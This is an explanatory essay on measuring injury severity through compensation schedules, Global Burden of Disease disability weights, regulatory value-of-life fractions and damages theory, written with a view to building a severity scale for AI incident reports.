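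In the 1973 examples, the highest number of weeks for a foot was less than twice the lowest. The dates and body parts differ, but limits on weekly pay seem likely to account for much of the gap in dollars. Those limits can reflect neglect as much as judgment. In 1972 New Jersey's ceiling for temporary disability rose automatically with average wages and stood at $101 a week, while its ceiling for permanent partial disability had stayed at $40 for several years. The commission calculated what a worker on the state's average wage would get if an injury halved his earning power for the next 30 years. The award covered 13.6% of the loss in New Jersey, and less than 30% in each of the 29 jurisdictions the commission could compare.

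Budgets have also shaped the British amounts. In a 2025 House of Commons debate (Hansard, *Criminal Injuries Compensation Debate*), the MP Laurence Turner said that ministers changed the scheme in 2012 with the express intent of saving £40 million to £60 million a year, and that the tariff had not risen since. A victim's total payment has been capped at £500,000 since April 1996. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, calculates in *Crime victims compensation lags thirty years behind inflation* that inflation would have raised the cap to £1,015,284. In *Victim compensation scheme*, the Victims' Commissioner expressed disappointment that the government had abandoned a wholesale review in April 2025. A freeze on every entry preserves the ratios between injuries, but anyone who takes the pound amounts at face value will understate all of the injuries.

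### Do higher ratings mean larger losses?

An arbitrary origin wouldn't matter much if the numbers matched how injuries affect people. In 1973 the commission found no reliable study of how much pay workers lost because of particular impairments. Robert Reville, Seth Seabury and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, produced one for California in 2005. They matched 241,685 of almost 350,000 permanent disability claims, for injuries between 1991 and 1997, to state wage records.

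To estimate what each worker would have earned without the injury, they used uninjured people at the same firm who had been earning similar amounts. The loss over three years, as a share of expected earnings, is

(coworkers' earnings − injured worker's earnings) / coworkers' earnings.

On average, California's ratings tracked earnings losses well. Workers rated 1–10% lost about 5% of their earnings, and those rated 91–100% lost more than 60%. The size of the differences between ratings also matched the differences in losses fairly well. Workers in the 41–50% band lost about 34%, nearly three times the 12% lost in the 11–20% band, and their ratings were about three times as high.

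The ratings were much worse at comparing injuries to different body parts. Among workers with ratings of 1–5%, those with back injuries lost about 4.6% of their earnings and those with knee injuries about 0.9%. In every higher band, shoulder injuries led to larger losses than back injuries, knee injuries or loss of grip. Psychiatric claims differed most from the rest, with average losses above 38%. Even low-rated psychiatric claims led to larger losses than all but the highest-rated physical injuries in the comparison. Doctors can usually tell which of two knee injuries is worse, and the ratings reflect that. It is harder to judge whether a knee injury is worse than a shoulder injury, and an AI harm scale would need the schedule for this kind of comparison.

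Burton and colleagues re-examined data on Wisconsin men injured in 1968 and found that average losses rose closely in line with ratings across all injuries combined. Among men rated 11–15%, however, leg injuries cost 31.7% of earnings, while arm and hand injuries cost 12.8%. The leg figure comes from only about nine men, so the size of that gap means little on its own, but the much larger California study found the same kind of problem.

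Doctors examining the same worker also disagreed. In the California cases with several ratings, doctors hired by the worker gave an average rating of 37.07%, compared with 28.29% from doctors hired by the employer or its insurer and 30.43% from examiners who were plausibly neutral. It isn't clear how much of the gap came from vague rules and how much from each side choosing a sympathetic doctor. Ratings in an incident database would involve no opposing sides, but also no medical examination.

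Earnings are also an imperfect test of severity, because they depend on what happens after the injury. In the 41–50% band, workers who were still with the same employer two years later had lost only 13% of their earnings, against 34% for the whole band. Some were probably less badly hurt, in ways the rating missed. But some may have had an employer who found them lighter work, so the same injury reduced their earnings less.

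In a 2007 report, an Institute of Medicine committee examined how the US Department of Veterans Affairs rates disabilities. The committee had to consider both lost earnings and lost quality of life, but the department's regulations define its percentages as the average loss of earning capacity in civilian jobs. In a study for the committee, Burton and colleagues argued that the ratings could be tested only against actual earnings. In practice, the schedule itself determines how much earning capacity a veteran has officially lost, so the ratings would match that official loss by definition. They set quality of life aside.

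That choice matters most for mental conditions. If veterans' ratings had the same fault as California's, a veteran with a low rating for a psychiatric condition could lose more pay than one with a high rating for a physical injury. A veteran who kept a job through years of distress would show little loss on this test, even with accurate earnings data.

### California's attempt to recalibrate

If injuries with the same rating come with different earnings losses, the obvious fix is to adjust the ratings. Suppose shoulder injuries rated 10% cost workers 12% of their earnings on average, and knee injuries with the same rating cost 6%. Doubling every shoulder rating would remove this difference, and doctors could still rank shoulder injuries against each other as before. *Evaluating permanent disability ratings using empirical data on earnings losses* used California claims to test adjustments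 based on typical losses, and found that they substantially reduced the differences between body parts.

California's legislature took up the idea in 2004. *California's Workers' Compensation Permanent Disability Rating System* (Reville, Seabury and colleagues, 2005) describes the reform, which drew on an interim version of its findings. The reform replaced the state's old schedule, which had given weight to workers' own accounts of pain, with the American Medical Association's *Guides*. It also called for the new ratings to use data on long-term income losses from injuries to different body parts. Reville and colleagues welcomed the use of earnings data but warned that the reform as a whole might cut benefits and leave some claimants with none.

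The legislature changed the rating system again in 2012. *Benefits and Earnings Losses for Permanently Disabled Workers in California* (Dworsky, Seabury and colleagues, 2016) found in early results that these changes had raised ratings and benefits, but that their effects on fairness between workers were "detectable but small". Recalibration had worked well in calculations on past claims. But it became law alongside a new medical standard, changes to benefits and a campaign to cut employers' costs, so it is hard to tell how much the earnings data helped.

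Dworsky and colleagues also found that permanently disabled workers earned 30% less than expected in the second year after injury, and that losses were substantially higher for people hurt during and after the 2008–2009 recession than for people hurt before it. Changes in who was getting injured, especially a shift towards lower-paid workers, explained nearly half of the increase. Much of the rest may have come from injured workers having more trouble finding work. An AI severity scale tied to earnings would have rated the same shoulder injury as worse in 2009 than in 2006. It would also be hard to apply to a child or a pensioner who lost a hand, since neither earns a wage.

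## How are disability weights measured?

Health statisticians give each health state one disability weight between 0 and 1 and apply it to everyone in that state, whatever their age, job or country. The weights don't depend on pay, unlike ratings tied to earnings.

A weight only describes how bad a state is at any one moment. To get a total, statisticians multiply it by time. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, give the standard formulas:

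DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

YLD = cases × disability weight × duration in years

Suppose 100 people each break a forearm, and each fracture takes eight weeks to heal. The weight for a recent forearm fracture is 0.028, so

YLD = 100 × 0.028 × (56 / 365) = 0.43.

Each person with this fracture loses the equivalent of about a day and a half of healthy life. The death of somebody with 40 years left to live adds 40 DALYs, as much as about 9,300 of these fractures. Anyone who thinks 9,300 is too high or too low disagrees with the disability weight of 0.028 used to calculate it.

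For permanent injuries, the analyst also has to choose when to count the loss. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates ill health and early death around the world, counts everyone living with a condition in a given year, so a lost arm adds its weight to the total every year the person lives with it. The older approach counts the loss from all future years in the year of the injury. That would suit an AI incident database better, since each incident would be recorded with its whole loss.

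The GBD study's first weights came from small groups of experts. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) lists a panel of ten for the set published in 1996, which covered 483 conditions. Critics objected to relying on health professionals and to requiring the panel to make trade-offs between lives. The 2010 round of the GBD study used new weights based on responses from the public.

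### Who is healthier?

For the new survey, reported in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues first sorted 1,160 consequences of disease and injury into 220 health states. With medical experts, they wrote a short description of each state in everyday language, covering the main symptoms and what the person would find hard to do. They generally left out the name or cause of the condition. The description for one level of asthma mentioned wheezing, coughing and shortness of breath more than twice a week, which made daily activities difficult and sometimes woke the person at night.

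Interviewers then questioned 13,902 adults, face to face in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and by telephone in the United States. Another 16,328 people answered online. Respondents said which of two imaginary people in different health states was healthier. Each person interviewed judged 15 random pairs drawn from 108 states. The researchers had chosen states that they could describe in 35 words or fewer and that could plausibly last a lifetime. The online survey covered all 220 states, including short illnesses.

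The question "who is healthier?" was simple so that people without schooling could answer it, since it only requires comparing two people. In Bangladesh, 43% of respondents had no schooling, and it would have been hard to ask them for a number between 0 and 1. The online respondents, by contrast, were volunteers, and 93% of them had gone on to higher education.

The survey produced 379,492 answers, and the researchers used probit regression to turn them into distances. The method assumes that two states close together in severity will divide opinion, and that two states far apart will not:

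P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(h_A − h_B)

Here h_A and h_B are the positions of the two states on a line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If half the respondents pick A, the two states are at the same point. The gap is half a unit if 69% pick A, one unit if 84% do, and two units if 98% do.

This model is almost the same as the Bradley–Terry rule for reward models, with a slightly different curve, and it has the same weakness of using agreement to measure how far apart two states are in severity. The survey partly reduces this problem by including many states between extremes such as a missing toe and a severed spinal cord, so that the model can add up smaller gaps. But people may also disagree because a description is confusing, or because deafness and back pain are hard to compare, and the model treats all disagreement as evidence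 that two states are similar in severity.

Individual answers were also fairly noisy. Across the 2010 survey and a later European one, 7,810 people saw the same pair twice, as their first and fifteenth questions. Only 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of thousands of answers, so it is a bigger problem for anyone copying the method with a few dozen annotators.

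### How the line gets its 0 and 1

The paired comparisons only rank health states relative to one another. Like a reward model's scores, the resulting scale has no true zero, and it doesn't show how losing a leg compares with death.

To fix this, the researchers used a second kind of question, called population health equivalence. Respondents compared the health benefits of two programmes, such as one that saves lives and one that prevents an illness. If people think preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition, they judge one case to be a fifth as bad as a death, so the condition gets a weight of 0.2.

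Only one of the four versions of the online survey included these questions, and they covered just 30 health states. The researchers used those 30 to work out how positions on the line correspond to weights, and then applied the same conversion to all 220. Leaving out a final averaging step, the conversion for a weight w is

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a − b × h,

where a and b are two constants. The left-hand side keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

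All the weights are calculated using a and b, so these constants affect how the states compare with each other as well as with death. Raising a by 0.69 would double w / (1 − w) for every state. A weight of 0.02 would rise to about 0.04 and a weight of 0.5 to about 0.67, so the worse state would go from 25 times as bad as the milder one to about 17 times. If b were a fifth larger, a mild state that was ten times as bad as another would become about 16 times as bad. The order of the states would stay the same in both cases, so the second set of questions matters only to someone who uses the distances between the weights.

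The evidence for a and b is thin. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) reports a further survey of 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, which used both kinds of question. The paired comparisons worked well, but the pattern of answers to the equivalence questions suggested that many people were choosing at random, so the researchers kept the link to death from the 2010 online survey.

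The public supplied the relative positions of the conditions, but a small, self-selected group, the educated volunteers of 2010, supplied the conversion that gives those positions their meaning. The volunteers may have understood a difficult question better than the public did. Haagsma and colleagues raise a related objection to paired comparisons. People who answer "who is healthier?" don't have to give anything up, so their answers can't show what they would sacrifice to avoid a condition. A developer needs that information to decide how many amputations it would be worth risking to prevent one death.

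### Health loss or welfare loss?

Salomon and colleagues deliberately used the word "healthier" in the survey question because they wanted the 2010 weights to measure health loss alone. Earlier weights had not clearly separated health loss from welfare loss. The researchers pointed out that many laws and treaties give health a special status. They also thought that people around the world would be more likely to agree about health than about welfare, which depends on support from others, personal preferences and the society one lives in. For example, two people with the same leg amputation have the same health loss, but the one with disability insurance may have a smaller welfare loss.

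This choice seems to have lowered some weights. A blind person can be physically fit, so a respondent may consider them fairly healthy and still think going blind would be a disaster. Salomon and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to about 0.20. The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01, about the same as for a lost thumb. For the chatbot user who lost a hand, the weights would cover reduced function and pain, but not the loss of a job or the end of a career as a pianist.

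It is less clear whether respondents can keep health and welfare apart, or whether the researchers did so in their descriptions. King, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease*, noticed that the GBD descriptions were inconsistent. The one for treated epilepsy mentioned anxiety about future seizures, but the one for asthma mentioned no anxiety about future attacks. So they wrote a second version of 36 descriptions, adding or removing a psychological, social or family consequence in each. They recruited people online and kept 1,592 of 3,012 responses after removing incomplete, careless or hurried ones. Each respondent saw one version of every description and rated the described person's health from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible).

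On average, the extra information lowered ratings by only 0.78 points. Information about consequences for raising children had the largest effect, lowering ratings by 2.09 points, while information about social consequences lowered them by just 0.16. Ratings for some conditions changed much more, in both directions. The extra information lowered the rating for a moderate brain injury by 9.1 points and raised the rating for kidney failure treated with dialysis by 5.2. That increase is hard to explain if respondents simply counted the added consequence as one more harm. King and colleagues suggest that extra detail may push judgments towards either extreme.

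These results suggest that respondents mostly rate health rather than welfare, with some large exceptions. But anxiety is arguably a health problem itself, so a respondent who lowers a rating because of it hasn't necessarily confused the two. King and colleagues also note that the effect, which they measured with a slider, might differ in paired comparisons.

### How much can the wording matter?

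Hearing loss was a much more dramatic example in the next revision of the weights. In the 2010 survey, severe, profound and complete hearing loss had weights of 0.032, 0.031 and 0.033. These weights implied that a person with severe hearing loss would be hardly any worse off after losing the rest of their hearing, and that complete hearing loss was about as bad as mild tension in the neck, which had a weight of 0.040. The survey's descriptions of hearing loss had left out how hard it can be to communicate with other people and the isolation that may follow.

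For the GBD's 2013 round, the researchers added these consequences to the descriptions of the three most severe levels, and the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215. They also added incontinence to the descriptions of spinal cord injuries, and the weight for a treated injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296.

Most of this difference seems to come from the wording, because new respondents can't explain much of it. Among the 185 states whose descriptions stayed the same, no weight changed by more than 0.13, and more than half changed by less than 0.01. However, the new weights also reuse the answers from 2010, which makes the two sets look more alike than two separate surveys would.

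Incontinence is a loss of bodily function, so a description of paralysis that omits it is incomplete by any standard. Isolation has more to do with how a person's life goes, and a deaf person surrounded by people who sign may not be isolated at all. Adding isolation to the description of deafness gave a more believable weight, but it also brought back some of the welfare loss that the 2010 study had tried to exclude.

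Wording can also raise a weight for the wrong reasons. The descriptions of drug dependence mentioned drug use, although the researchers had avoided naming causes elsewhere. In 2010 the weight for heroin dependence was 0.641, compared with an earlier 0.25 for illicit drug use in general. Salomon and colleagues suspected that some respondents were expressing disapproval. AI developers who ask annotators to compare harms could easily have the same problem, for instance if one description mentions that the victim was committing a crime.

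### Three rounds of weights

Changing the method can matter as much as changing the wording. Chatterjee and Gosselin (2015), in *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India*, compared the GBD 1990 weights, which came from the expert panel, with the GBD 2010 weights. Cataract blindness had a weight of 0.600 in the 1990 set. The 2010 set has no separate entry for it, but a near match, blindness in general, has a weight of 0.195. The table also includes the 2013 weights, and its 1990 figures for deafness and paraplegia come from Haagsma and colleagues.

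| Condition | GBD 1990 | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.600 | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Complete hearing loss, without ringing | 0.213–0.233 | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.725 (any paraplegia) | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Broken hip or thigh, treated, long term | 0.272 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Poisoning | 0.611 | 0.171 | 0.163 |
| Open wound | 0.108 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
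| Severe diarrhoea | 0.119 | 0.281 | 0.247 |

Between 1990 and 2010, the GBD researchers changed the judges, the questions, the descriptions and what they were measuring, so nobody can say how much each change affected the weights. The weight for deafness ended up almost the same as the experts' original figure. For open wounds, the public's weight was about a twentieth of the experts' and did not return to the earlier level. Haagsma and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that produced disability weights, and the highest and lowest weights they found for paraplegia, 0.725 and 0.047, both came from the GBD study.

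Chatterjee and Gosselin also tested whether the choice of weights mattered in practice. They calculated the DALYs averted by treating 3,445 inpatients at a private hospital in northern India, using both the 1990 and the 2010 weights. The total for surgery was 11,517 with the 1990 weights and 18% lower, at 9,401, with the 2010 weights. The totals for individual types of operation changed much more. The benefit of 201 cataract operations fell from 2,599 DALYs to 156, while that of 636 planned caesareans rose from 593 to 2,957. Cataract surgery ranked as the hospital's most valuable surgical service under the older weights, but much lower under the newer ones.

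Part of the fall for cataracts came from the analysts' decision to match the patients to moderate loss of vision, with a weight of 0.033, because they thought it the most appropriate of the 2010 categories. If they had chosen blindness instead, the benefit would have been roughly 920 DALYs. People who code AI incidents would often face this kind of decision, because news reports of damaged eyesight rarely include the severity.

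### Injuries with and without treatment

For several serious injuries, the GBD study has one weight for people who receive treatment and another for people who don't. These are the 2013 weights for the long-term effects:

| Injury | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| One arm amputated | 0.039 | 0.118 |
| Both arms amputated | 0.123 | 0.383 |
| One leg amputated | 0.039 | 0.173 |
| Both legs amputated | 0.088 | 0.443 |
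| Broken hip | 0.058 | 0.402 |
| Severe burns | 0.135 | 0.455 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck | 0.296 | 0.623 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck | 0.589 | 0.732 |

Other injuries have only one weight. The weight is 0.011 for a lost thumb, 0.006 for a lost toe, 0.005 for one or more lost fingers, and 0.017 for loss of sight in one eye. Weights for the long-term effects of a brain injury range from 0.094 (minor) to 0.637 (severe). The 2013 revision also removed some odd rankings. In the 2010 list, losing fingers had a higher weight than losing a thumb, and losing both arms, with treatment, had only a third of the weight of losing one. The 2010 list had a single weight for losing one arm, with or without treatment, which helps to explain the second result.

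Disability weights have wide uncertainty intervals. For an untreated arm amputation, the 95% interval runs from 0.079 to 0.167, so the upper end is about twice the lower. These intervals come from resampling the survey answers, so they don't reflect how the weights might have differed if the researchers had described the injury differently. The 2010 interval for complete hearing loss ran from 0.020 to 0.052, far below the later estimate of 0.215.

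The weights also rank some injuries differently from the compensation schedules. The US federal schedule allows 200 weeks of compensation for the loss of hearing in both ears and 312 for the loss of an arm. Under the 2013 weights, complete deafness is nearly twice as bad as an untreated arm amputation and more than five times as bad as a treated one. Under the 2010 weights, losing an arm was about four times as bad as complete deafness.

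The weights in the table depend heavily on treatment. An untreated broken hip has about seven times the weight of a treated one, and for a leg amputation the ratio is more than four. Recording a greater loss makes sense when the victim can't get an artificial leg. But with these weights, the same faulty advice from the same chatbot would count as more harmful in a place with poor hospitals, and a developer would need to know, or guess, what care each victim received.

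The lost hand shows how much this can matter. The GBD list has no entry for a hand, so the nearest weight is the one for an arm. Over forty years, an untreated amputation comes to 40 × 0.118 = 4.7 DALYs, and a treated one to 40 × 0.039 = 1.6. If the thousand people who fell ill all had moderate diarrhoea for a week, with a weight of 0.188, their loss comes to

1,000 × 0.188 × (7 / 365) = 3.6 DALYs.

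So the hand is a greater harm than the thousand illnesses only if the user goes without treatment. With the 2010 weights, it would be the greater harm in either case, by 5.2 DALYs to 3.9.

The DALY formula also assumes that a loss lasting twice as long is twice as bad. In the European survey, some respondents imagined that both conditions in a pair would last a lifetime, and others that both would last a week. The results were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.981 across 108 states, which supports using one weight for long and short spells of the same condition. But the two conditions in a pair always lasted equally long, so the survey did not test whether doubling the duration doubles the harm.

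### Which weights are current?

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington has led the study since the 2010 round. The latest round is GBD 2023, according to IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2023 (GBD 2023) Data Resources*. Turner and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the current weights are the ones on IHME's website for the latest round. The only surveys they name as the basis for these weights are the 2010 survey and the European one from 2013. Apart from national studies, no newer survey seems to have replaced these, so the GBD 2023 weights appear to be based on answers that people gave between 2009 and 2013.

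A developer who adopts the weights should record which round of the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study they came from. Turner and colleagues found that some analysts still use outdated weights and others use weights the GBD study never adopted. Using the same round for two incident reports makes them comparable, even if some of its weights later turn out to be wrong.

Using the current weights also requires knowing how many people are in each health state. In the 2013 list, the weights for hearing loss range from 0.010 to 0.316, depending on severity and whether the person also hears ringing. Even the GBD researchers often lack this information. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), the report of the 2023 round, states that for most conditions with several levels of severity, the split between levels is based largely on a few surveys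 in Australia and the United States.

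## Does compensation after an injury show what preventing it is worth?

Compensation schemes value an injury after it has happened to a known person, while safety regulators value it when it is still a small risk spread over many people. Anyone who uses monetary awards to decide how far apart harms should be on an AI harm scale therefore has to ask whether the award for a lost hand also shows what preventing that loss is worth.

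Compensation for an injury can be far less than the value placed on preventing it. Under the US federal schedule, a worker on $1,200 a week with no dependants gets $195,200 for a lost hand. If the US Department of Transportation (DOT) graded the same injury as "serious", it would value prevention at about $1.5 million.

### How regulators value an injury before it happens

DOT starts with the value of a death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page that the department keeps up to date, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Economists estimate such values from surveys, or from what people do when they trade money against risk. For example, if a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year pays $1,420 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are accepting

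$1,420 × 10,000 = $14.2 million

for each expected death.

The department then values each injury as a fraction of the VSL. The fraction depends on the injury's grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). Somebody with several injuries counts at the highest grade among them, called the MAIS. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2011), in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, set out the current fractions, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, still uses them in its *Crash Cost Methodology*. At today's VSL they give these values:

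| Grade | Fraction of VSL | Value of preventing one injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| 2 Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| 3 Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| 4 Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| 5 Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| 6 Unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

Preventing one death is therefore worth as much as preventing nine or ten serious injuries, or about 333 minor ones. These values leave out medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs, which FMCSA adds separately.

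The fractions show the share of a victim's remaining quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) lost to each grade of injury, not what people would pay to avoid it. Trottenberg and Rivkin used QALYs because they thought research could not produce a credible willingness-to-pay figure for every possible injury. A QALY counts a year in perfect health as 1 and death as 0, the reverse of a disability weight. The fraction of 0.105 means that the victim of a typical serious injury loses 10.5% of their remaining quality-adjusted life.

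Lawrence, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Revised Injury Cost Model*, describe how researchers built the underlying scores. Four physicians first rated how each injury from grade 2 to grade 5 typically affects six aspects of functioning, including mobility, pain and appearance. They gave separate ratings for the first year, years two to five, and the rest of the victim's life. Researchers then added a seventh aspect, long-term inability to work, using records of 452,000 occupational injuries. They combined the seven into one number using published surveys of how bad people think each kind of loss is. They based the scores for grade 1 injuries on how much time people took off work, so Lawrence and colleagues consider the scores for bruises and grazes too low.

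DOT bases the value of preventing a death on willingness to pay, then uses health scores much like disability weights to set the values for injuries as fractions of it. This method assumes that people would pay in proportion to the health they stand to lose, so preventing ten injuries that each involve a tenth of the health loss of a death is worth as much as preventing one death. The assumption is a reasonable working rule, but it was not derived from what people actually pay.

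The VSL is uncertain. The department used $2.5 million in 1993, $5.8 million in 2008 and $9.1 million for 2012. One review of the research found a median of about $7 million in 2000 dollars, while another put the value at $1.5 million to $2.5 million in 1998 dollars. In its 2008 guidance, which Trottenberg and Rivkin attached to theirs, the department told officials to recognise the "essentially subjective quality of VSL". However, a developer who only wants the ratios between injuries can ignore this uncertainty, because changing the VSL multiplies every value in the table by the same factor. It matters only when somebody compares an injury with a sum of money, such as the cost of a safety feature.

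### Why a fair award can be far below the prevention value

One theory of damages treats an award as an insurance payout. Customers pay for a firm's legal liability through higher prices, much as they would pay a premium, so the right award is the amount of cover they would have chosen to buy in advance. Insurance moves money from when a person is well to when they are injured, which is worth doing if a dollar helps more after the injury than before it. A dollar clearly helps more when there are hospital bills to pay and no wages coming in, but it may not when the injury causes chronic pain or the loss of a sense of smell.

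In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (1977), Cook and Graham worked out the theory for things that money can't replace. A person might pay a great deal to protect such a thing and still want little insurance against losing it. For example, few parents insure a young child's life for a large sum, although most would spend heavily to keep the child safe. In 1992 the economists John Calfee and Paul Rubin applied the same reasoning to court damages and argued that consumers would not choose to buy insurance against most nonfinancial losses.

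The sums can differ widely. Suppose a woman has $1 million to live on for the rest of her life, and her wellbeing depends on the logarithm of her money, so halving it always lowers her wellbeing by the same amount. An injury would cost her no money and leave an extra dollar as useful to her as before, but it would lower her wellbeing as much as losing half her money would.

She would buy no insurance against this injury, because the payout would do her no more good than the premium. But to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of the injury she would pay

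$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.5^0.001) ≈ $693,

so a thousand people like her would together pay about $693,000 to prevent one injury. And if the injury did happen, it would take a further $1 million to make her as well off as before. The same injury is therefore worth nothing, $693,000 or $1 million, depending on whether the question is about insurance, prevention or full repair.

The example assumes that money is equally useful before and after the injury. Somebody who loses a hand may need an artificial one, an adapted car and help at home. A dollar probably does more for them than it did before, so they would want some insurance. After a brain injury that leaves a person unable to enjoy most of what money buys, a dollar beyond the cost of care might do less for them.

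The insurance argument implies that awards fall furthest below prevention values where money helps least, which will often be at the top of a severity scale. If awards were always a tenth of prevention values, the ratios between injuries would be the same and a developer could use either set, but an uneven gap changes those ratios. The British tariff is an extreme case, since it pays less for a death than for a lost hand. That makes sense as compensation, because the dead victim can't receive anything, but it puts the two harms in the wrong order for anyone deciding which to prevent.

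### Damages as a deterrent

Awards also affect how careful people are. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that lawyers now call the Hand formula. Somebody is negligent if they fail to take a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens.

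Suppose a guard for a factory saw costs $500 and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance that a worker will lose a hand. If the loss is valued at the federal award of $195,200, the expected loss is $195 and the guard isn't worth buying. If it is valued at DOT's figure for a serious injury, the expected loss is $1,491 and the guard is clearly worth buying. A firm that expects to pay only the federal award has no financial reason to fit the guard.

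On this view, damages that only match the insurance people would have bought are too low, because they let firms ignore most of the harm they cause. In *Dollars and Death* (2005), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein noted that American regulators count the value of a life to the person who might lose it, whereas courts in most states, when awarding damages for a death, concentrate on lost income and support for dependants. They argued that regulators and courts should learn from each other, and that damages should include the value of the lost life itself.

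Awards designed to deter bring in another complication. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, summarise the standard economic argument for making some wrongdoers pay more than the harm they did. Some injurers are never caught or sued, so those who are should pay

total damages = harm / probability of being held liable.

If a firm does $200,000 of harm to each victim and only one victim in four wins a claim, each successful claim should bring $800,000. That sum may give the firm the right incentive, but only $200,000 of it reflects the injury. A developer who used such awards to measure severity would rate a concealed injury as four times as bad as an identical one that everybody noticed. Sunstein and colleagues also warn that large damages could make firms too cautious, because fines and safety rules already deter some of the same behaviour.

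In practice, jurors don't seem to set awards this way. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) reviews experiments in which people chose punitive damages for the same wrongdoing with different chances of detection. The chance of detection made no difference to the awards. In another experiment, a strong majority rejected lowering penalties when detection was likely. Real awards therefore probably fit neither theory well. They are too generous to be efficient insurance, if Calfee and Rubin are right, and jurors don't work out what amount would deter wrongdoing.

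The theories conflict mainly because a court uses one payment both to deter injuries and to help the victim. A government could instead fine a firm $1.49 million for a lost hand and give the victim whatever sum would help most. An AI severity score isn't used to pay victims, so it doesn't need to reflect how much money would help them. A developer deciding which faults to fix first needs to know what preventing the resulting injuries is worth.

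### The same injury, priced before and after

McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer (1995), in *Framing the Jury*, tested whether the wording of jury instructions affects awards for pain and suffering. Some mock jurors were asked to consider how much money would make the victim whole after the injury. Others were asked to consider how much someone would have wanted in advance to agree to the injury. The second group's awards were roughly twice as high.

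The insurance argument can't explain this difference, because both instructions ask for the sum that would leave a person no worse off with the injury and the money than with neither. In standard economic theory the two answers should be identical, and in the example above both would be $1 million. The gap more likely reflects people's familiar tendency to demand more to give something up than they think it is worth once it is gone. The selling price also differs from a VSL, which reflects what people would pay, out of limited incomes, to reduce a small risk. Income doesn't limit how much they can ask for in return for an injury that is certain to happen.

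A doubling would not distort a severity scale if it applied equally to every injury. It would matter if a developer mixed the two kinds of number, for instance by using court awards for physical injuries and asking annotators for selling prices for invasions of privacy. The invasions of privacy could then be rated twice as severe only because of how the question was asked.

### Agreement on ratings, disagreement on dollars

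*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the best-known experiment on dollar awards, reported that people largely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's behavior was and how severely to punish it, but not about how many dollars the defendant should pay. The details here come from the companion report by Sunstein and colleagues.

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and wrote ten stories in which a customer sued a firm over an injury. They varied the size of the firm, and in some stories the harm to the customer, to make 28 versions. Each person read one version of every story and assumed that the victim had already received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behavior was, and another rated how much the firm deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. A third group chose an amount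 of punitive damages.

The researchers simulated juries by computer. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 people's answers at random and took the middle one as the verdict. They repeated this many times to see how well one set of 28 verdicts predicted another. A correlation of 1 means the two sets matched perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated. The typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage, 0.89 for punishment and 0.42 for dollars. With 30 people on each jury, the correlation for dollars rose to 0.80.

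Sunstein and colleagues blame the dollar scale, which has a zero but no upper limit and no agreed reference point. Psychologists see the same thing when they ask people to rate the loudness of sounds with numbers. If one listener rates a sound 200 and a louder one 500, another listener who rated the first sound 10 will probably rate the second 25. They use different numbers but agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud as the first. Giving everyone the same reference point, such as "call this sound 5", removes much of the disagreement.

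If people judge injuries the way they judge sounds, a developer could get usable ratios by fixing the value of one injury and asking people to rate the others against it. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others in which mock jurors' awards for pain and suffering varied much less when the jurors saw average awards or examples from similar cases. Compensation schedules also give everyone the same reference points, but these can still be arbitrary, as the origins of the 312 weeks for an arm suggest.

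The experiment is weaker evidence about injuries than it may seem, because people rated the firm's conduct and the punishment it deserved, not how badly the victim was hurt. When the researchers made the injury worse, outrage didn't change and the punishment ratings rose only slightly, but the average award rose from $727,599 to $1,171,251. So the high agreement was mostly about blame. The ratings also used a scale with only seven steps, which makes agreement easier, partly because it doesn't record how much worse one case is than another.

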